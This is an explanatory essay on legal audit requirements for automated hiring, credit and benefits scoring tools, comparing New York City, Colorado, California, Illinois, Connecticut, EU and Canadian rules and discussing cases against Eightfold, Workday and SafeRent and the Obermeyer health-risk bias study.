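# Algorithmic audit requirements for decision-support systems, and whether audits can promote social justice without state enforcement

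## Audits, decision-support systems and the meaning of state enforcement

An algorithmic audit examines a software system against stated expectations so that someone can hold its makers or users to account. In hiring, lending, criminal justice and welfare, many of these systems are decision-support systems, which give a score, ranking, flag or recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. Some governments have begun to impose an audit duty, a legal obligation to submit such a system to an audit. New York City's hiring law, in force since July 2023, is an early example. Without any such duty, some companies choose to have their systems audited, and journalists, academics and campaigners run audits uninvited. Whether audits can promote social justice without state enforcement depends a good deal on what "audit", "social justice" and "state enforcement" mean, and people use all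 three terms loosely.

### A scored job application

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik applied for jobs in 2025 through Eightfold AI's hiring platform. Neither got an interview, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc*. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold on behalf of all applicants in their position. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that the platform combines each application with information from the employer and from outside sources such as LinkedIn, scores the applicant from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success", and passes the ranking to the employer. It also alleges that recruiters typically review only the highly ranked candidates and often discard the others unread. Eightfold denies the allegations, according to Bloomberg Government.

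According to Eightfold, each score rates one candidate for one job in half-point steps, and the platform can sort a job's candidates by score. Recruiters, it says, may open the applications in any order and hire anyone they choose. The company writes that the model "does not replace human decision making". On this account, a recruiter who could see the two women's scores rejected them, but on the plaintiffs' account the scores may have decided the outcome before any recruiter looked.

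Eightfold is the vendor, the firm that builds and sells the system. Its customers are the deployers, the organisations that use the system on people. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice name Microsoft, PayPal, Starbucks and Morgan Stanley among them. Kistler and Bhaumik are the affected people. The regulator is New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which wrote the detailed rules for the city's hiring law. The auditor is BABL AI, an Iowa City firm that examined Eightfold's model under that law, and Eightfold is the auditee.

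BABL AI passed the model in March 2026, and Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) reports the figures. A group's impact ratio is the share of its candidates who scored at or above the overall median, divided by the same share for the highest-scoring group. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. Women scored at or above the median in 62.8% of assessments and men in 60.5%, so the ratio for men was about 0.96. The lowest ratio for any combination of sex and race was 0.88. Some facts on the same page weaken the pass. Eightfold ran the tests itself, and the gender figures, based on 23.8 million assessments, leave out about 75 million records with no known gender. BABL AI also declined to say whether the city's law covers the model.

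Passing the audit does not answer Kistler and Bhaumik's lawsuit, because their claims are not about discrimination between groups. They rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law on credit and background reports, and argue that it entitles applicants to see and correct what Eightfold has compiled about them. An impact ratio of 0.96 does not help a candidate whose profile contains the wrong job history. The same system can meet one set of expectations and fail another, so an audit result means little unless the reader knows which expectations the auditor applied.

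### What counts as an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) offers the most usable definition of an audit: an independent assessment of an identified target, through "an evaluation of articulated expectations", with accountability as its aim. Independence here requires only that the assessors be operationally distinct from the engineers who built the system, so they may work for the same company. The target must be a specific system or a close stand-in for one. The expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule. But the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of four UK regulators, warned in its 2022 discussion paper *Auditing algorithms* that an audit without commonly agreed standards can give advice but no assurance.

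An audit should aim at accountability, which separates it from several similar activities. An impact assessment is mainly a forecast, usually written before launch, in which the organisation behind a project records whom the system might harm and how it plans to limit the harm. UK data protection law requires organisations to send such an assessment to the regulator before they start processing personal data if a high risk remains that they cannot reduce. An auditor may later check whether the organisation made the assessment and kept to it. Usage varies, however, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum counts impact assessments among audit methods.

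A product evaluation measures how well a tool works, typically its accuracy, for the people who build or buy it. The same measurement can form part of an audit if someone outside the development team carries it out and the tool's maker has to answer for the result. In a research study, there may be no one who has to answer for the result. Computer scientists often test ideas about fairness on a model they trained for the purpose, and Birhane and colleagues excluded those papers from their collection of 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022.

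Social scientists have long used the word "audit" more narrowly, for a kind of field experiment with roots in civil-rights activism. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes its usual form, matched testing, in which researchers send in real or fictitious applicants who differ only in a trait such as race and compare how employers or landlords treat them. For example, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered over 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four varied résumés each, and résumés with white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than comparable ones with Black-sounding names. BABL AI's audit of Eightfold instead compared the scores of the people who happened to apply, who differed in many ways besides sex and race. Equal rates in such data do not establish that two equally qualified applicants would receive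 the same score.

Audits also differ in depth. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum distinguishes three types: governance audits, which check policies and paperwork; empirical audits, which measure inputs and outputs; and technical audits, which examine the data, code and method. The Eightfold audit combined governance and empirical methods. Besides the impact ratios, BABL AI reviewed screenshots of the company's risk register, read meeting minutes and heard oral testimony from staff. An empirical audit can reveal a disparity without revealing its cause, so the regulators treat it as a possible first step towards a technical audit. Developers retrain some models weekly or even daily, and audit results from before a retraining may not hold after it.

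### Internal, commissioned and outside auditors

An internal auditor works for the auditee. A commissioned auditor is a separate firm that the auditee hires, as Eightfold hired BABL AI. An independent outside auditor has no contract with the auditee and is usually uninvited. The news organisation ProPublica worked this way when it compared a US risk-assessment tool's predictions of reoffending with actual reoffending over two years.

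Birhane and colleagues classify auditors only by whether they have a contract with the company they audit, so they count both in-house teams and hired firms as "internal auditors". Their reason is that both tend to test for compliance and to limit the company's liability, whereas outside auditors choose targets based on the concerns of the people they serve. The distinction between in-house and hired auditors still seems useful, because a hired firm has other clients and a reputation to protect, and it can resign. BABL AI's fee was fixed and did not depend on its opinion, a safeguard that a salaried team cannot offer in quite the same form. But a fixed fee does not stop a client from choosing a different auditor the following year.

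The word "independent" is especially confusing because statutes often use it for commissioned auditors. The "independent auditors" in the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, are internal auditors in Birhane and colleagues' terms. An outside auditor is independent in a stronger sense but, as an outsider, has poor access to the system and is exposed to corporate retaliation.

Regulators can act as auditors too. The UK's competition authority has sent digital "mystery shoppers" through comparison websites to see how consumers use them. A regulator doesn't need a contract with the organization it audits and, unlike a journalist, can demand data.

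### What social justice may mean

The narrowest aim that people attach to "social justice" is non-discrimination, which covers two ideas. One is that nobody should fare worse because of their race, sex, age or disability. The other concerns disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. An impact ratio gives some evidence about disparate impact, but it does not show whether a practice is justified, and it provides very little evidence about whether an employer treated a given person differently because of race.

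Fair distribution is a wider aim that concerns who gets jobs, credit, housing and benefits, and who is harmed by errors. A hiring tool could select applicants from every group at the same rate and still leave the distribution of good jobs much as it was, because it does not affect who had the schooling to apply or what the jobs pay.

The philosophers Iris Marion Young and Nancy Fraser both argued that distribution is too narrow a view of justice. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young objected to treating justice as a matter of distributing goods, because this takes for granted the institutions that produce the distribution: who makes decisions, how societies divide labour, and whose culture counts as normal. She defined domination as institutional conditions that keep people from taking part in determining their own actions. For hiring software, this raises the questions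 of who decided what a "match" is and whether applicants or workers had any part in that decision.

Fraser's standard is parity of participation, meaning that social arrangements should let all adults deal with one another as peers. Economic deprivation, low status (which Fraser called misrecognition) and exclusion from political decisions (misrepresentation) can each prevent this. Fraser also criticised Young for conflating economic and cultural injustice, since their remedies can conflict. For example, a programme that directs resources to a group may mark its members as deficient. These two writers supply the remaining senses of social justice, equal standing and a say in decisions. Kistler and Bhaumik's complaint is closer to equal standing than to distribution. They object to a hidden profile that they could neither inspect nor answer, and the objection would still apply if the profile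 had ranked them highly.

Some people reject every aim beyond the equal treatment of individuals. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1970s that "social justice" is meaningless as a description of market outcomes, because nobody decides those outcomes. His argument applies less well to a single scoring model, which a company designs, than to the combined effect of thousands of employers using such models. A legal version of the equal-treatment view is now US federal policy. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that an executive order of April 2025 made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds because, it said, the underlying statute bars only intentional discrimination. On this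 view, a low impact ratio alone is not evidence of a wrong.

Audits cannot resolve this dispute. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, analyses accountability as a relation in which one party owes another an account of something, by some standard. Accountability mechanisms can check compliance with an agreed standard, but they cannot supply the standard. Lechterman does allow that they can expose egregious wrongdoing even where people disagree about principles. Beyond such cases, anyone who claims that an audit promotes social justice has to say in which sense, because passing an audit for non-discrimination does not show that a system is just in other senses.

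### Four things the state can do

State enforcement is the use or credible threat of public power, such as inspections, fines, orders and court judgments, to make an organisation comply. It covers at least four functions, and a government can perform any of them without the rest.

- Compel information. The UK competition authority can require a business to hand over data and code, and can oblige individuals to attend interviews.
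- Compel an audit. The UK's financial regulator can commission a report on a firm from a "skilled person". New York City's law requires employers that use certain hiring tools to obtain a bias audit every year.
- Compel a correction. A regulator or a court can order an organisation to change a system or stop using it, or can fine it until it does.
- Uphold private rights and contracts. Courts can hear a claim by an affected person, or by a customer whose supplier broke a promise.

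A law can require an audit without requiring anyone to correct the problems it finds. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the core duties under New York City's law as an independent audit, a public summary of the results and notice to candidates. An employer that published an impact ratio of 0.6 could meet all three, although it might then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. People consulted by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum said that too little sometimes happens after an audit, particularly because those affected have no means of redress.

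A lawsuit against Workday, another vendor of hiring software, shows that these functions can be separated in practice. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and received only rejections, one of them less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers. The EEOC, the federal regulator for job discrimination, supported the suit in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024). Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate-impact claims proceed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), on the theory that a vendor may be liable as the employers' agent when they delegate screening applicants to its software.

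The regulator then withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and the executive order followed in April. The suit continued because, as Chang argues, the agency theory rests on the statute's text and common law, which neither step changed. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary permission for a collective age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. Workday asked the court in November 2026 to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that it is a software vendor that made none of the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those who joined. The hearing is set for March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated.

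In the Workday case, the plaintiffs also used the court to compel the company to hand over data. According to Workday, those data contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age. Even when a court compels a company to disclose its records, a disparity may stay hidden if nobody recorded the relevant trait.

### Readings of "without state enforcement"

Taken literally, "without state enforcement" means no law at all: no audit duty, no discrimination statute and no court that would hold a company to a promise. The only pressure on a company would come from publicity, custom, and people's refusal to buy from it or work for it. In practice, some law usually remains, and it may favour the auditee. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum reported that outside auditors risk legal sanctions for scraping, the automated collection of data from websites. Where no other law applies,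 a company can take its auditor to court, but the auditor has no corresponding claim against the company.

"Without state enforcement" can also describe a law that nobody enforces. Such a law still sets a standard, and some organisations will follow it out of conviction or habit. New York City's law comes close to this. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study with 16 experts and practitioners, found that it had failed to create an effective auditing regime. But the example is imperfect, because a company that obeys the law in case the regulator starts enforcing it is responding to a credible threat, which counts as state enforcement. Eightfold obtained an audit under the law without conceding that the law applied to it, and an outsider cannot tell how much of its motive was caution, marketing or principle. The Workday case also shows that enforcement can happen without agency action.

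A third possibility is a private agreement that courts would uphold. An employer can write an audit clause into its contract with a vendor, and a trade union can bargain for one. No agency is involved, and the parties may never go to court, but each knows that the other could sue, so the threat of state enforcement remains. Such agreements are therefore evidence that audits can work without a regulator, but not that they can work without the state.

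| Source of pressure | Reading on which the argument depends | What it still takes from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity from outside auditors | No law at all | Nothing, provided that the law does not punish the auditor |
| Buyers who prefer audited or certified vendors | No law at all | Nothing, until a buyer wants to enforce a promise |
| Boycotts and strikes | No law at all | Nothing, though legal protection for strikers makes them easier |
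| Voluntary obedience to an audit duty | A law that nobody enforces | A public standard |
| Audit clauses in purchasing contracts and union agreements | Private agreements that courts would uphold | A court that would hear the claim |
| Lawsuits by affected people | None of them, since a court judgment is state enforcement | Compelled evidence and a binding judgment |

The state can be both the deployer of a decision-support system and the enforcer of the rules that govern it. If a welfare office uses software to flag claims for investigation, for example, an order against the office from a court or data protection authority is still state enforcement. The order's force depends on how independent the court or authority is of the government whose system it examines.

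## Which systems an audit law covers and who decides

A decision-support system leaves the formal decision to a person, so it is unusually easy to dispute whether an audit law covers it. If the law covers only software that makes or dominates a decision, a deployer can exempt its tool by saying that a human decides, and people outside the organisation can rarely check this claim. The deployer then never has to test the tool, publish the results or answer for them.

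### New York City's three-part test

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to "automated employment decision tools" used in hiring and promotion. It covers employment agencies and employers in the city, including those employers' remote jobs that report mainly to a city office. An independent auditor must test the tool each year for bias by race and sex, and the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website before using the tool. The employer must also notify candidates how it will use the tool and what data it collects. Candidates may ask for a different process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it, for example as a disability accommodation.

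These duties fall on employers even though most lease their tools from vendors. *Null Compliance* (2024), a field study of the law's first months, links this choice to the city's jurisdiction, which covers employers within its borders but not software firms based elsewhere.

A tool falls within the law only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. Under the city's rules, any one of three uses is enough:

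- The employer relies only on the tool's output, such as a score or ranking, and considers nothing else.
- The employer treats the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's judgement.

Suppose two employers lease the same tool and combine three ratings of each applicant: the tool's score, a recruiter's rating of the résumé and a manager's rating of the interview. The first employer gives the tool 40% of the total and each human rating 30%. The tool has the greatest weight, so this employer needs an audit. The second gives each rating a third. No rating outweighs the others, so this employer needs neither an audit nor a notice, and its applicants lack the law's protection even though the same tool scores them.

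The first employer could even avoid being covered by the law without changing any decisions. It could average the two human ratings into one criterion called "staff assessment", with 60% of the weight against the tool's 40%, and every applicant's total would stay the same. A regulator might well reject such an obvious workaround, but it would first have to find out about it.

Stated weights are also a poor guide to influence. If managers give almost every interviewee seven or eight out of ten, their ratings barely separate the applicants, so the tool's score can determine most of the ranking with only a third of the weight. Similarly, if recruiters never open low-ranked applications, as Kistler and Bhaumik allege of Eightfold's customers, the ranking alone determines the outcome for those applicants, even though the employer can say that its recruiters were free to open any file.

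The employer applies the three-part test itself, and the law provides no formal way to challenge its answer. *Null Compliance* acknowledges that regulators commonly let firms judge whether a rule covers them. This can work when outsiders can observe the relevant facts, such as the height of a building, but this test depends on an employer's internal weights and habits. The employer also has a reason to read the test narrowly, because a published audit with a poor result could help someone sue it for discrimination, and no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish.

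### Why a missing audit proves little

To find out how employers were responding, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports (about 5% of the sample) and 13 notices (about 3%). These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 were using a tool that the law covers.

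The compliance rate depends on how many employers in the sample owed an audit. If 18 did, the 18 published reports would mean that every covered employer complied by publishing. If 100 did, the rate would be 18%, and if 391 did, it would be less than 5%. Nothing on the employers' websites narrows this range. These figures also assume that all 18 reports came from employers that owed an audit, which is doubtful because some employers may publish audits they don't owe.

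The study's term for this situation is null compliance. The term describes the state of public knowledge and carries no judgement on any particular employer. *Null Compliance* gives seven possible explanations for an employer with nothing to show, and they range from innocent to evasive:

- The employer uses no such tool. It owes nothing.
- It has an audit and notifies candidates by email or post, which the law allows. This explains a missing notice but not a missing audit.
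- It has published the documents somewhere that is hard to find.
- It uses a tool but has never heard of the law. This is a violation, though not a deliberate one.
- It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor, in an industry that barely existed before the law. If it is already using the tool, it is in breach.
- It has decided that its tool is out of scope. This may be correct, mistaken or a pretext.
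- It has commissioned an audit and is withholding the results to limit its legal risk. This is a violation, and a deliberate one.

All seven can look the same to a job seeker. This matters as much for private pressure as for official enforcement. The law was meant to work partly through applicants, who would read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools. Applicants cannot do this without knowing which employers use a tool, and a journalist who accuses an employer of hiding an audit may be wrong, because the law may not have required one. The published audits are also not a random sample. Nearly all showed impact ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools perform well or that employers with worse results did not publish them.

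Regulators have also had trouble deciding which tools the law covers. New York State's Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement in December 2025 and found that the city's consumer department had technical help available but did not consistently use it when making these decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

### Colorado's test of material influence

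Colorado has changed both which systems its AI law covers and what the law requires. Its 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to complete impact assessments, a form of self-assessment. The legislature delayed the act, then repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the replacement omits impact assessments, mandatory risk-management programmes and the duty of reasonable care. The replacement does not require audits either.

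Colorado's new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision. Such a decision affects a person's access to, selection for or pay in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. A decision on price or terms also counts if it would effectively limit access. To count as a material influence, the software's output must be more than a minor ("de minimis") factor and affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending.

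This trigger is wider than New York's. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August, gives the example of an employer that weights an automated score equally with its interviewers' scores. The draft would require the employer to explain this use to a rejected candidate. Under New York's second test, equal weight would keep the tool outside the law.

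How broadly the Colorado trigger applies depends on what counts as a minor factor. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions for comment. Under Standard 1, a factor is minor only if its effect on the outcome is trivial or incidental. Under Standard 2, it is minor if it is not a "substantial factor", which may be the case when other, independent information played a significantly larger role.

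Both standards presume that a system is covered if its output concerns the person in question, the decision-maker reviewed the output or it filtered what they saw, and the outcome matches it. The deployer may then rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, it could show that the decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output, or never saw it. Under Standard 2, it could show that a reviewer with authority and knowledge of the subject independently analysed substantial other information, and that this information supported the outcome. Most employers that read résumés and hold interviews could produce the evidence Standard 2 requires, so it would probably exempt more of them than Standard 1.

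The state appears to have chosen Standard 2. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the interim draft of 6 October adopts this standard and keeps the presumption. The Chamber supports the standard but opposes the presumption, arguing that it confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who reaches the tool's conclusion on independent grounds triggers the presumption, and the more accurate the tool and the reviewer are, the more often they will agree. Crenshaw adds that companies have less reason to pay for human review if it does not take a tool outside the law.

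It is true that a match between score and outcome is weak evidence that the score caused the outcome. But a presumption only determines who must produce the evidence, and the deployer can do so by having reviewers write down their own view before they see the score. An applicant cannot reconstruct this afterwards. The incentive argument also applies to the alternative, because a rule that exempts any reviewed decision gives companies a reason to buy the cheapest review that qualifies.

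Some exclusions in Senate Bill 26-189 do not depend on the presumption. The statute leaves out tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review, although a summary that omits an applicant's most relevant job can end the application just as a low score can. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technologies, so a system that flags benefit claims for suspected fraud may fall outside it, even though benefit eligibility is one of the seven areas. Most health-care organisations are exempt from the main duties except when they act as employers, and insurers are deemed compliant if they are subject to the state's separate insurance rules. The privacy group EPIC objects that many of the industries most likely to use such technology are exempt.

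A covered deployer must notify people beforehand and, within thirty days of an adverse outcome, explain the decision and the software's part in it. People may then ask for corrections to inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, for human review. These rules are not yet in force in early December 2026; the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives their start date as 1 January 2027. The company xAI had challenged the 2024 act in court, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the case could delay the new law (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still listed 1 January as the start date.

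### California, Illinois and Connecticut

California's new rules on automated decisions, made under its consumer privacy law, start on the same day but apply much more narrowly. They cover software only if it "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The first employer in the earlier example, which gave its tool 40% of the weight, could therefore need an audit in New York but fall outside California's rules if its reviewers met these three conditions. The rules also exempt businesses below certain thresholds of revenue and data use, whereas Colorado's statute has no size limit and covers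 non-profit organisations.

A business covered by the California rules must give notice, answer requests for information and, with some exceptions, offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. It must also assess the risks of using these systems, but it may do the assessment itself. California's civil-rights regulations for employers, in force since October 2025, are broader and also cover software that only facilitates a human decision. They prohibit discriminatory use and make anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim, but do not require it.

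Illinois regulates AI in employment decisions regardless of how much weight a tool has or who reviews it. Under amendments to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, an employer violates civil rights if it uses AI in a covered employment decision and the use has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers must also notify employees that they use AI for these purposes. The definition of AI includes generative systems and AI features in ordinary office software. The law does not require audits. Cunningham and Witt report that, as of June 2026, the state had postponed its detailed rules on notice.

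Connecticut's law, which begins in October 2027, draws on New York's but replaces the audit with a written notice. It applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. Courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination claims, which gives employers some reason to commission an audit even though no law requires one.

### Europe and Canada

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists purposes for which software is presumed high-risk, such as filtering job applications, assessing a person's creditworthiness or determining eligibility for public benefits. Classification depends mainly on the use intended by the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A hiring tool is therefore normally classified the same way for two employers that use it as intended, unlike in New York.

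But under the Act, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The Act names four such cases: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a human has already completed, detecting departures from earlier decision patterns, and doing preparatory work for an assessment. The last is the easiest to stretch, since a vendor could describe almost any score as preparation for a human's judgement. The Act limits this by denying the exemption to any system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their work performance or economic situation. A tool that scores applicants on their likely success would usually count as profiling.

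For most listed uses, including hiring and credit, the provider assesses its own compliance. An outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems. Public bodies and certain private deployers, including those that score creditworthiness, must themselves assess the effects on fundamental rights. As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, so whether they apply yet depends on that amendment.

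An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, also covers some scores. It has applied since 2018 and restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. For years a company could respond that its software only produced a number and that somebody else decided. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a version of this argument after it gave a bank a low score for a loan applicant and the bank refused the loan. The applicant asked how the score had been calculated, and SCHUFA declined to give the details, citing trade secrecy. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023.

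The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant could not get an explanation from the agency, which would have made no decision, or from the bank, which would not know how the score was produced. The vendor's responsibility therefore depends on how the deployer uses the score. National courts must decide how heavily the deployer has to rely on it, and a bank that consults a score alongside much other evidence may still fall outside the ruling. When the restriction applies, the agency needs a legal ground for the decision and must provide safeguards, which can include human intervention and a chance to contest the outcome. The regulation also requires a self-conducted impact assessment for extensive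 automated evaluation of people, but not an independent audit.

Canada's directive on automated decision-making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, has the broadest wording. It covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, so a system is covered even if an official signs the decision. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and publish the result. Systems above the lowest level also need peer review, which may come from experts elsewhere in government or from universities. The directive does not apply to private companies.

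| Law | What brings a tool within it | Independent audit, self-assessment or notice | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Output is the sole or weightiest criterion, or overrules others | Independent audit and notice | In force since July 2023 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Output materially influences a consequential decision | Notice, explanation and review | Starts 1 January 2027 |
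| California privacy rules | Output replaces human decision-making | Self-assessment and notice | Automated-decision duties start 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Employer uses AI in a covered employment decision | Notice | In force since January 2026, detailed rules postponed |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Output is a substantial factor in an employment decision | Notice | Starts October 2027 |
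| EU AI Act | Intended purpose is on the high-risk list and no exemption applies | Mostly self-assessment | Original date August 2026, postponement proposed |
| EU data protection law after SCHUFA | Recipient draws strongly on an automated score | Self-assessment and individual rights | In force |
| Canada's federal directive | Tool assists or replaces an official's judgement | Self-assessment, with peer review above the lowest level | In force |

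Only New York City requires a general bias audit by an independent auditor, and its law has one of the narrower triggers in the table. The broader laws mostly require notice or self-assessment. This pattern may reflect political bargaining as much as principle, since a duty that costs little is easier to impose on many organisations.

### Ways to narrow the deployer's discretion

The simplest remedy for null compliance is a public register. New York City has no central collection of audits, so the students had to search employer by employer. A collection would save time but would still leave *N* unknown. To determine *N*, employers above a certain size would have to declare every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whether or not they think it needs an audit, and file even if they use none. Failing to file would then break a rule, and anyone could check whether an employer had filed. An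 employer could still lie, but a former recruiter or a vendor's customer list might expose the lie. At present, employers often make no statement that could be checked this way.

A law can also make deployers or vendors justify an exemption. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that considers a listed system exempt must write down its reasons before selling it, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in a public database. The Commission's 2025 proposal would keep the written reasons and drop the registration. Regulators could still check the claim, but journalists and affected people would no longer be able to find out that a provider had made it. Colorado's presumption goes further in one respect, because a deployer that fails to produce evidence remains covered by the law.

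Coverage could instead depend on a tool's effect on people, however the employer describes its process. One indicator is how often applicants with low scores advance. If almost none do, the law could treat the tool as influential even if a human signed every rejection. The Chamber's objection applies here too, because a good reviewer and a good tool will often reject the same people. A regulator could therefore exempt employers who show, on a sample of applications, that their reviewers reach similar results without seeing the scores.

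Wider coverage would bring in many small deployers and trivial tools, and an annual independent audit for each would be expensive. A law could require registration and notice for all of them and reserve the audit for tools that affect many people or high-stakes decisions. Canada's impact levels work roughly this way. However, the department that wants to use a system rates it by filling in the questionnaire, which restores some of the discretion that the broad definition removes.

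## Testing the tool: data, accuracy and group disparities

A law that covers a decision-support system must also specify what the auditor tests. New York City's law requires auditors to compare how often a tool gives different groups a favourable result. A tool that ranked applicants at random would do well on that comparison, because it would favour no group, but its scores would be useless. In a fuller test, the auditor first checks whether the tool predicts the right thing, then whether it does so better than a simple rule, and then how different groups fare.

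### What the tool predicts

Organisations often have no record of what they want to predict, such as which patients most need care or which applicants would do the job well. Developers therefore train the software to predict something that is recorded, such as past spending or supervisors' ratings. If this substitute is biased, the predictions will be too, a problem known as label bias. For health-care models, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has auditors check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

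The best-known example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It studied one of the commercial tools that US hospitals and insurers were using to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes of extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. The study used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score and referred those above the 55th to their doctors.

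The software predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with how ill patients were instead. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

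The gap arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to doctors' treatment of Black patients, those patients' lower trust in the health system, and barriers that come with poverty, such as difficulty getting transport or time off work. A tool that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

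The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or training process. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

Auditors can use the same method on other tools by finding a measure of the real goal that the developer did not train on, then comparing groups with equal scores on that measure. The measure may also be biased. A count of diagnosed conditions, for example, will miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues also used blood pressure readings and laboratory tests, which showed the same pattern.

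Hiring tools can make the same error because they often learn from past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, which may reflect bias about race and sex. For Eightfold's score of "likelihood of success", an auditor would need to know what counted as success in the training data. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes a tenant-screening case that raised a similar issue. Rental applicants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent over a score that drew on credit history. Some of them held housing vouchers, which guarantee the landlord's rent, so their credit history was of little use in predicting whether the landlord would be paid. SafeRent settled in 2024 and agreed to change how it scores voucher holders.

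### Accuracy against a simple rule

A tool's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 500 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, an office that treated every claim as honest would be right 95% of the time, so software that classifies 94% of claims correctly does worse than that. A more demanding baseline is a rule based on one or two obvious facts, such as a job applicant's years of relevant experience. The auditor should test the tool on cases that were not used to build it, because software can fit its training data closely and still predict new cases badly.

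Staff can explain a simple rule, and the person affected can check whether staff applied it correctly. Replacing that rule with a complex tool that predicts no better loses both advantages without any benefit in return. New York City's law does not require an accuracy test, so an employer can comply without knowing whether its tool predicts better than a simple rule.

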